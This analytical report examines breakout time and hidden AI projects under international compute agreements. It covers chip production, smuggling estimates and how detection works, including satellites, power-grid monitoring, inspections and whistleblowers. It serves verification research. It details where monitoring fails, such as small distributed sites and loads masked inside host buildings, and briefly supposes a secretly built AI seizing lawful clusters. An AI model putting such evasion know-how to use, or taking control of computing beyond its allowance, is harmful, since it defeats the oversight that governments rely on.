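Logic fabs that make phone and laptop processors can switch to AI chips fairly quickly. Live in the Future cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that AI's share of capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which many new AI processors use, rose from 5% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. TSMC is also converting older 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. If AI uses only an eighth of advanced logic capacity, a government that commandeered the rest could increase the supply of AI processors about eightfold, provided it had enough memory and packaging.

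A violator would not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging at first. Factories that make ordinary memory could divert wafers to HBM, but they would still need equipment for stacking the chips. Conventional packaging cannot provide the dense connections that modern AI chips rely on. The violator could fall back on processors with ordinary memory and packaging, but these would train models less efficiently.

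An agreement could therefore close only the HBM and packaging lines and let the logic fabs serve other customers. But inspectors would have to confirm that almost none of the specialised equipment remained, since 5% of today's packaging capacity would be enough for a dangerous batch of chips.

### A breakout estimate for new chips

The table combines these times. The estimates cover the period from the decision to leave until new chips ship in large numbers, and assume the violator has kept its chip designs.

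| Industry under the agreement | What the violator has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips still in production | Keep the output | Days |
| Logic fabs making other chips, HBM and packaging lines ready for use | Start new logic wafers | About 7 months |
| All advanced lines idle but intact | Restart them, then start wafers | 8 months to 2.5 years |
| HBM and packaging lines dismantled, logic fabs running | Buy and install new equipment | 1 to 3 years |
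| Advanced fabs dismantled | Build new fabs and bring them to full output | 3 to 5 years |
| Fabs and makers of chipmaking equipment dismantled | Recreate the industry | A decade or more |

The figure of a decade or more is MIRI's estimate. The range for new HBM and packaging lines is the least certain, because it depends partly on how long the current shortage lasts.

The violator would also have to install the chips and train the model. It could prepare the data centre while the chips were being made, so a project that began with blank wafers might finish training on 100,000 chips about eight or nine months after the decision. A party that already holds 100,000 suitable chips with a fast network would need only about 45 days. Dismantling its factories would not lengthen that time, because it would not need new chips. Closing factories matters when the agreement has also cut the number of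 existing chips, or when a dangerous model requires far more compute than the existing chips can supply.

### How quickly production outgrows the stock

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. That was down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

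If sales grow steadily at this rate, the total stock grows at the same rate, and one can work out yearly output as a share of the stock:

output per year = ln(2.5) × stock ≈ 0.92 × stock

Factories would thus need about 13 months at constant output to produce as many chips as already exist. If output kept growing, they would need nine months. The assumption of steady growth fits a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

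Suppose two governments destroyed 90% of their chips but left the factories ready to resume full production. Once new chips began to ship, output at the earlier rate would double the remaining stock in about 40 days and replace the destroyed chips in about a year. In the third quarter of 2026, a single supplier, the American company Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it produces for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom would ship the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in less than five days.

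The same growth makes the date of a production halt important. If the industry kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of chips would be about six times as large after two years, and 84% of it would have been made in those two years. A halt agreed in 2028 would leave governments with about six times as much hardware to find and monitor as one agreed in 2026. A violator with six times the hardware could complete the same training run in as little as a sixth of the time.

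### Ageing and failure

Without new production, the existing stock would shrink as chips failed, though it is unclear how fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, but the exact figure is disputed. Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more computing for the same electricity. If nobody could buy newer chips, owners might keep their existing ones in use longer than they do now.

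Epoch AI has also found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to provide less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. This is mainly because Nvidia has sold so many newer chips, so the figure is not a rate of decay.

The table shows how many of 100,000 chips would still work at three illustrative failure rates. At the highest rate, a chip lasts about four and a half years on average.

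| Chips lost each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77,000 | 60,000 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 59,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 |
| 20% | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 |

With 35,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 83 days instead of 29. Better algorithms could easily offset this increase. Losing 20% of the chips each year makes a training run 25% longer annually, but even slow algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year cuts the compute required by a third, so the run would still get about 17% shorter every year. Chip failures would lengthen breakout time only if restrictions on research held progress below 1.25-fold a year. An owner could also slow the losses by keeping some chips switched off as spares.

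Governments that wanted to keep using AI would probably want to replace failed chips, so some chip production would have to continue. If a fifth of the stock failed each year, replacing it would take a little over a fifth of current output. An industry of that size would need at least five years to double the stock, even if no more chips failed. But if the closed production lines were left intact, a violator could expand production much sooner by reopening them. A replacement scheme would therefore preserve breakout time better if the parties dismantled the surplus capacity.

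### Halting or dismantling production

Most proposals for international agreements would monitor chip production without ending it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them and find that six would track chips through production and two would cap the number made. One of those two, MIRI's draft treaty, would also halt production at any fab that monitors could not track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the fab, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find.

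Tracking chips helps against secret diversion but does little against open breakout, since a government that has left the agreement can keep what its factories produce. A cap on production limits how many new chips are in production when the government leaves, but it could then restart its idle production lines.

Advocates of dismantling want governments to shut the most advanced fabs and the companies that supply them. They suggest compensating the owners and buying back undeclared chips, perhaps at well above the market price. Governments might also need to keep track of the industry's former engineers to prevent anyone from secretly building a new fab. The advocates see this as less intrusive than monitoring how everyone uses computers, which they fear will follow if AI chips remain plentiful while dangerous AI gets cheaper to build.

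MIRI's estimate of a decade or more for rebuilding is plausible if the equipment makers close too. TSMC takes five to seven years to bring a new process into production, even with experienced staff and working suppliers. However, a violator could use an older process that it had already mastered and make up for slower chips by making more of them. That would save years of development, although the violator would still need lithography machines and a building.

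Secretly rebuilding chip production looks unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. As the compute needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough. But they expect monitors to lose the ability to find hidden data centres first, because even a small fab is easier to detect than the data centre it would supply.

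The main objection to dismantling is that it would harm the rest of the economy. TSMC's most advanced processes, from 7 nanometres down, brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Smartphones accounted for 22% of total revenue, and cars and connected devices for another 9%. Even the 66% from high-performance computing includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. One advocate of dismantling replies that smartphones and laptops have improved little in recent years, so consumers would lose little besides AI if chips went back a decade. That may be true for a typical phone user, but it leaves open whether the older factories could meet the demand that the advanced ones now serve.

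Closing only the lines that make AI chips would cost other industries much less, and might help some of them. *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) reports that the AI boom's demand for memory has already raised costs for smartphones and laptops. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) describes similar pressure on factories that use older processes. If AI chip production stopped, other industries could buy the wafers that now go into AI chips.

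The AI industry and its suppliers would bear most of the loss. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and has committed $265 billion to Arizona. It is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. Every new plant increases the number of chips that a violator could make, but it also makes dismantling politically harder by adding to what governments would have to write off or compensate.

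## Hidden development: where the chips come from and how fast it goes

A party that breaks out openly can use every chip on its territory and whatever its factories produce. A secret project has only its covert stock, the chips the party never declared. It therefore has less compute and usually takes longer, but other governments cannot respond until they find it.

### Open, hidden and mixed routes

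Open breakout suits a government that has many chips in well-connected data centres and expects its rivals to respond slowly. With 100,000 chips and a finished design, it could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days, while the Iran deal's full snapback procedure took 65 days. A government that expects a quick and damaging response, and can wait longer for its model, would do better with a hidden project. Secrecy may also suit a company, which could not openly defy its own government for long.

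How much a hidden project can gain depends on the cap. A single cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would pass the MIRI draft's general limit in about an hour and a half. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in six days and 10^27 in two months. By then, the project might well have overtaken every model the parties had kept. Under Plan A, the same project would be competing with lawful developers that together had hundreds of times as many chips and kept raising the permitted level of capability.

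Plan A's scenario gives a Chinese hidden project less than a 10% chance of both staying secret and progressing fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing and cheating even if the project failed. This explains why China might sign better than it explains why China would cheat, since China would get the American slowdown either way and could lose it if the United States discovered the project. Cheating makes sense only if discovery is unlikely or the penalty is mild. The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry doubted that either government would cheat, since both would have signed out of genuine fear of AI.

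A violator can also combine the two routes by preparing in secret and then openly taking over declared chips for the last stage. In the slowest earlier estimate for open breakout, experiments on 100,000 chips took 354 of the 512 days. Running those experiments first on 50,000 hidden chips would take about two years. Other governments would then see only the remaining 158 days of rewiring and training, or 45 days if the declared site already had a suitable network.

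The same critic raised another mixed case, in which a secretly built AI takes control of a few per cent of Plan A's lawful clusters. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, 2% would be 4 million, or eight times the hidden stock in Plan A's scenario. This route would attract a government that has plenty of declared chips but fears that others would stop a long open project. It needs fewer hidden chips than a fully secret project, and it leaves others much less time to respond than an open breakout does.

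### Chips without a known owner

One way to estimate the covert stock is to count the chips that factories have made and subtract those that analysts can trace. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's ownership data. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, which leaves about 3.4 million with a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

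The reduction from 4.5 million untraced chips to one million is a judgement. Most of the million are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into, so the figure is a poor guide to how many chips anyone has deliberately hidden. A government could also exceed it by taking chips from a company that analysts had already identified as the owner. Analysts may know who owns a chip but not where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips.

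A single hidden site would probably hold much less than the total stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. A site with 10,000 would take 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if the government had many more chips elsewhere.

### Chips diverted before an agreement

For *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimated how many chips China could set aside if it expected a deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project reasoned that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC can reveal where most of the others went. The full analysis is in the plan's Covert Project Supplement. A discussion of the plan, which lists suggestions for further research, quotes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1%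 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval).

That estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and carries out the diversion well, and that the United States competently enforces the policies the plan recommends. It counts only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, so American analysts might still have strong suspicions. The stock could be larger if enforcement were weaker or China started earlier.

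The percentages look small because they are shares of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, China held about a tenth of that compute at the end of 2025. If it still held a tenth when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about a seventh of China's own.

0.1–1.4% of 200 million H100-equivalents is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The commenter who quoted the supplement gave its median as 1.5 million. One of the plan's authors replied that this figure does not account for detection, which would reduce the expected stock. The scenario uses about 500,000.

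### What chip smuggling shows

Smuggling provides evidence about real attempts to evade chip controls. The United States has required export licences for the most powerful chips since 2022 and has denied them by default for sales to China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

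Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. For chips leaving lawful supply chains, it compiled indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled up the result by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a rate that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

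For the market inside China, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. It estimated 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and used a general range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. After adding chips that buyers import without a reseller, its median was 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method, which has more documented cases behind it.

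Both calculations are fragile. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the documented chips. Removing the Supermicro case would halve the documented total. The indictment in that case explicitly claims that only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, although other passages suggest that most did. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether investigators find 10% of smuggling or 80%.

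Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) collected reports that included a single $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Epoch AI gives CNAS's estimate for 2024 as about 140,000 smuggled chips (range 20,000 to 800,000), compared with its own figure of 169,000. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market partly on CNAS's. A later estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, of 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, also builds on CNAS's work.

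Smuggled chips would not necessarily stay hidden under a treaty. Reselling them is legal in China, and ordinary companies there probably use many of them, so the Chinese government could find and declare them. It could also leave undeclared the chips that Chinese companies had made or bought lawfully, which the smuggling estimate does not cover.

| Approach | Estimated chips | Share of world compute | Main uncertainty |
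|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing owners | About 1 million | 5% | How many untraced chips are in ordinary use |
| Diversion before a deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million in 2029 | 0.1–1.4% | How well the United States enforces its controls |
| Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3% (1–7%) | How much smuggling comes to light |

Some smuggled chips may be among those without a known owner, so adding the estimates could count them twice. The estimates give different shares of the world's chips partly because the diversion estimate is for a later date, when the world would have about ten times as many chips. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 0.3% of a world stock of 200 million. If a tenth of the smuggled chips failed each year, about 480,000 would still work at the start of 2029, which is close to the number in Plan A's scenario. A government could assemble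 a stock of that size without a new smuggling operation, but it would have to collect the chips from their current users without anyone revealing it.

### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

In Plan A's scenario, the hidden Chinese project reaches superintelligence in about 2044, about 14 years after the agreement takes full effect. One reader asked why it would take so long when developers racing without a deal would have reached it by 2031. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The hidden project has about 500,000, or about one two-hundredth of the number used for research.

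The project also offers a rule for converting a shortage of chips into lost time. It estimates that ten times less research compute would make an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, six times slower. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If the rule holds at every scale, then

slowdown = r^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ r^0.78

where r is the leading developer's research compute divided by the hidden project's. Comparing the hidden project with all 100 million research chips gives an r of 200 and a slowdown of 62. That overstates the gap, since no developer in a race would have all those chips. If five companies shared them equally, r would be 40 and the slowdown about 18. The table uses this comparison to show how many years a hidden project would need for each year of progress by a leading developer at full speed. It is a rough extrapolation from the rule, not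 a result from the project's own model.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 7 years | 18 years | 28 years |
| 1.5 million | 4 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 2.8 million | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |

The reader estimates that the deal takes full effect about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence, so the times in the table also approximate the hidden project's total time. The central estimate for 500,000 chips is fairly close to the scenario's 14 years, but with 1.5 million chips the time falls to about eight years. The claim of more than a decade therefore depends on enforcement keeping the hidden stock of chips well below what the authors think China could divert before detection.

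The speed of a hidden project also depends on how progress is assumed to scale with compute. In Gan's model and Cotra's formula, speed rises with the square root of compute, so a tenfold cut slows progress only about threefold. On that assumption, a project with 500,000 chips would need about six years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role, finding that the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which a hidden project with a fixed number of chips would be relying on.

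Chip failures would slow a long project further. If a tenth of 500,000 chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, about 174,000 would be left after ten years. Lawful developers would meanwhile be adding chips. In the scenario, their AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, while the hidden project's AI gets there only in 2043. Plan A aims for superintelligence in 2040 instead of extending the pause for several decades, partly so that the work the agreement is meant to protect is finished before a hidden project could succeed.

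### Better methods, stolen models and a late start

The estimate of more than a decade is most vulnerable to progress in methods, because a hidden project could copy the research that Plan A requires companies to publish. Plan A accepts this risk. It tries to limit progress in methods and to raise capabilities mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. If published methods made each chip ten times as productive, the project's time would fall from 18 years to three under the rule above. That improvement would take about two years if methods improved threefold a year, and nearly six if restrictions held progress to 1.5-fold a year.

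A commenter on the research suggestions argued that the hidden stock might already be large enough for superintelligence. The commenter estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million chips, a small share of the world's total, could do the work of about 1.5 million brains at normal speed, or of 15,000 brains running 100 times as fast. Nobody has such a method, and the comparison does not show how long it would take to find one.

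The authors replied that Plan A would heavily restrict research into new methods. The commenter then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering a forbidden method. The restrictions would not prevent this, although the project would have few chips for experiments and could not openly recruit researchers. If methods eventually became efficient enough to train a dangerous model on academic computers, Astral Codex Ten expects that agreements between countries that do not trust each other would stop working, because anyone might be hiding a few suitable machines.

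Stealing the weights of a lawful frontier model could save a hidden project even more time than using a published method, because the project would not have to train a model itself. At 10% utilisation, 500,000 chips running a trillion-parameter model would produce about 25 million tokens per second, enough for half a million copies at 50 tokens per second each. The scenario assumes that the parties quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft, and that they resume scaling in January 2030. The AI Futures Project describes that date as flexible but considers it important that the parties can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. It also wants better estimates of how much a hidden project could gain by distilling lawful models, which would not require stealing weights.

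The hidden project would also need less time if the agreement came late. In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can take over programming in AI research, and the authors find hidden projects much more worrying if the agreement begins after that point. Under the sixfold rule, a project with 500,000 chips would need about 18 years to match a year of full-speed progress, but only four and a half to match three months. After a late agreement, the project would also start with stronger models, which could do more of the research.

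The authors disagreed about hidden projects while writing the plan and remain substantially uncertain. They attribute most of their uncertainty about the sixfold rule to not knowing how fast software is improving now. Treaty negotiators could reasonably use the model to compare policies, since it is fairly clear that fewer hidden chips and slower leakage of methods would both delay a hidden project, but they should not rely on it to guarantee ten years.

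### Training across many small sites

A project could also train one model across many small sites, each with too few chips to attract attention. Google DeepMind tested a method for this called Streaming DiLoCo, which greatly reduces how much data the sites exchange. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reports that models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters trained this way scored about as well as ordinarily trained ones. The largest would have taken about 2 × 10^21 FLOP at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is one fifty-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP and too little to require monitoring under the MIRI draft.

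The largest decentralised run mentioned earlier used about 0.1% of the compute of a frontier run. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^23 FLOP, or a tenth of the MIRI draft's general limit. These results do not yet show that scattered chips could train a frontier model, although *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that they could come close.

The hardware would be expensive, but a government could afford it. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so 100,000 chips would fill 6,250 clusters. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 per cluster, they would cost about $3.1 billion. That figure doesn't account for any efficiency lost to the slow connections between clusters. The chips would cost about the same in a single building, but spreading them out would also mean running thousands of sites and keeping them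 all secret.

Consumer devices are a less certain route. Koopmanschap and Barten leave graphics cards for home computers out of their analysis, but expect hardware progress and low-bandwidth training to make such devices more useful to a violator. A cap limited to specialised AI chips would miss them. Small sites can be expected to matter more, mainly because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. At threefold annual progress, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^23 in a little over six years, or in about four years at the sixfold rate. Decentralised training has already reached 10^23 FLOP.

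## How long a hidden project can stay hidden

Plan A estimates that a hidden project with 500,000 chips would need more than a decade, and other governments could discover it at any point during that time. A project that needed only two years would give them far fewer opportunities. How much protection slow progress offers therefore depends on the chance of discovery in any given month.

### Detection as a chance per month

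Suppose that other governments have a constant chance m of discovering the project each month. If one divides a month into n short intervals, the project survives each interval with probability 1 − m/n and survives t months with probability (1 − m/n)^(nt). As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−mt), so

probability of discovery by month t = 1 − e^(−mt)

The average time to discovery is 1/m, or 100 months at a rate of 1% a month and 20 months at 5%.

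| Length of project | 1% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 45% |
| 2 years | 21% | 70% |
| 5 years | 45% | 95% |
| 8 years | 62% | 99% |
| 14 years | 81% | Over 99.9% |

The hidden project in Plan A's scenario lasts fourteen years, and the earlier estimate for a project with 1.5 million chips is eight years. With 50,000 hidden chips, a full set of experiments would take about two years, after which a government would openly take over declared chips for the final training.

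Discovery is useful only if it leaves time to respond. If a response takes a year, others must discover a two-year project in its first year. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, the chance of discovering it in time is 45%, compared with 70% over the full two years. The same delay hardly matters for a 14-year project, where even at 1% a month the chance falls only from 81% to 79%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, which could serve as a standard for detecting hidden projects. Reaching 90% takes a detection rate of 1.4% a month against a 14-year project, but 9.6% against a two-year one.

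Nobody has measured m for an AI project, and it would not be constant. It would probably be highest while workers were building the site and delivering equipment, then fall once the chips were running.

### What satellites can find

Chip records usually identify a chip's owner but not its location. They are still valuable. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. After that, no new chips can reach a hidden site.

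Larger sites are much easier to find, because the main sign visible to satellites is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

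Koopmanschap and Barten base their size limit largely on one image classifier. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. This is weak evidence for a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies may have better detection methods. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Chance of finding the site |
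|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | High, and hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Fairly high, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Low, because it resembles many ordinary buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Very low from outside |

These limits will change if chips keep improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, the power that new chips would need to match 100,000 H100s would fall from 130 megawatts to about 12, close to the level at which the classifier began to fail. A halt in chip production would prevent this, since a covert stock of old chips does not become more efficient.

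Satellite images need support from other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as one independent check alongside permits and company publications. Inspectors can visit a suspicious building, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), both satellites and inspections would work poorly against well-hidden sites with strong security.

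### Electricity records and random inspections

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity use can reveal small sites, because a load of 100 kilowatts is common among businesses. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, because the analysis uses the pattern of consumption as well as the amount. The analysis covers sites of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, each site would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, the same as 20 American homes.

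Most businesses use much less power at night than during the day. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly flat load, with average use above 90% of the peak in a typical month. A hidden site with a flat load and its own meter would therefore stand out. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates drew 20–40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

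A site inside a larger business is harder to find because the host's consumption can mask it. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. Inspectors could visit some of them at random. If they visit a share s of the hosts and the project has k sites, then

probability of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − s)^k

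To complete 10^26 FLOP within two years, a project would need about 131 sites with 16 chips each. Inspectors who visited 2.3% of the hosts over that time would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites, which is equivalent to a detection rate of 12.5% a month.

| Training run completed in two years | Sites with 16 chips | Random inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 |
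| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding one site can expose the whole project. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute a run needs, which makes it harder to find. If required compute falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years, and inspectors will need nine times as many visits to have the same chance of finding it. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

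The figures hold only if inspectors find the hidden chips every time they visit a host that has them. If inspectors missed them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. They would also need nearly twice as many if screening of electricity records missed some sites at smaller hosts, as it did when Parshall tested a very simple screening method. If small sites could hide inside much larger hosts, the figure for 10^26 FLOP would rise to about 6,700 inspections a year.

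Parshall's calculation applies only to a private project in a country whose government wants to find it. If the government runs the project, it can withhold or falsify electricity records and refuse inspections. It may also be able to generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, which is more than enough to run 100,000 H100s. Foreign inspectors are also unlikely to get permission for thousands of random visits a year, so this method is better suited to a government policing its own companies.

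### Purchases, intelligence and whistleblowers

Large data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records can reveal a project even when its chips are well hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests searching news reports and social media for unexplained construction. This evidence is most useful before a site opens. Small sites leave less of it because they can use ordinary equipment.

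Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit spies and follow money without the other side's permission, which makes them especially important against a government-run project. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues expect the agreement's technical body to get its key intelligence from member states. The body would have to protect this information well enough that those states' agencies were willing to share it. Outsiders cannot estimate how well the agencies would do because their capabilities are secret.

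Whistleblowers become more likely as a project grows. Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year. With 200 participants, the combined rate is about 1.7% a month, which gives a 33% chance of exposure within two years and 94% within 14 years. Scher and colleagues think people working on a secret project might come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves. However, a government could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple to set up but uncertain in effect, because their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

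Even a project spread over small sites needs people to maintain it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site would need about one visit a year from a hardware technician, so one or two technicians could look after 131 sites. But electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment.

### When weak sources reinforce one another

If several sources are independent, their monthly detection rates can be added together. One source with a monthly rate of 1% has a 21% chance of finding a project within two years, while six such sources have a 76% chance. Koopmanschap and Barten give an example of how two sources can complement each other, in which a data centre that looks like a warehouse from above may still use far more electricity than a warehouse should.

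Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for AI agreements. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, so they reveal little about undeclared chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A loyal and well-disciplined staff would weaken all three of these, so they are less independent of each other than they appear when the project is hidden.

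A weakness shared by several sources can greatly reduce the benefit of having many. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a project is so well hidden that only one of the six sources can detect it. The chance of discovery within two years then falls from 76% to 60%. If the project exists but goes undiscovered for two years, the chance that it is this well hidden rises from 30% to 59%. A long period without a discovery is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the simple formula implies, because a project that has stayed hidden that long is probably harder to find than average.

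As compute requirements fall, a hidden project can use a smaller site, which needs less cooling, power, equipment and staff. Nearly every source of evidence therefore becomes less effective at once.

### How long nuclear sites stayed hidden

Nuclear history offers some evidence about real detection rates. The dates below are approximate, and each period ends when the site or programme became known outside the country.

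| Hidden site or programme | Work began | Discovery | Time hidden | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and intrusive inspections |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs obtained by Israel |
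| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

These projects stayed hidden for a combined total of about 21.5 years, or 258 months. Other parties exposed four of them, which gives a discovery rate of about 1.6% a month. At that rate, a two-year project would have a 31% chance of being discovered, and a 14-year project would have a 93% chance.

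The true rate could be lower, because the calculation leaves out sites nobody has found, or higher, because governments sometimes know about a site before they announce it. Western agencies had watched Fordow for years before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Five cases are also too few for a precise estimate, and a large data centre uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant.

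Routine inspections of declared material exposed none of the five. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how inspectors compare a state's declared material with their own measurements and watch declared buildings with cameras. The IAEA regularly did this in the 1980s at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear complex, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enrichment in other buildings there. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires states to declare more locations and gives inspectors wider access.

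The Syrian case shows why satellite images are often not enough. American analysts had noticed the building before 2007 but could not tell what it was, because Syria had disguised the reactor's shape. Photographs taken inside the building showed that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed it in September 2007.

### False alarms and ambiguous evidence

A more sensitive detector finds more hidden sites but also raises more false alarms. Parshall's simple test flags a customer whose monthly electricity use rises by 20% and stays high for six months. It flagged 17 of 804 meters with no hidden chips behind them. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use enough power on average to run a 16-chip site. If the same share of them triggered the test, it would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 131 sites of a hidden project, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

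Also requiring consumption to become steadier reduced the 17 false alarms to four, but missed about half of the hidden sites that the simpler test had caught. Parshall also tested a method that looks for the repeating rise and fall in power during training. Its designer can set it to raise about one false alarm a day on each power line. The United States has around 200,000 local distribution lines, so inspectors would need other evidence to decide which alarms to follow up.

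Checking an alarm uses up part of the response window. In August 1998, news reports revealed that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The two governments negotiated for months over access. American inspectors entered in May 1999 and found empty tunnels, but the delay left open whether the tunnels had always been empty. A nine-month delay would be harmless against a 14-year AI project but could be disastrous against a two-year one.

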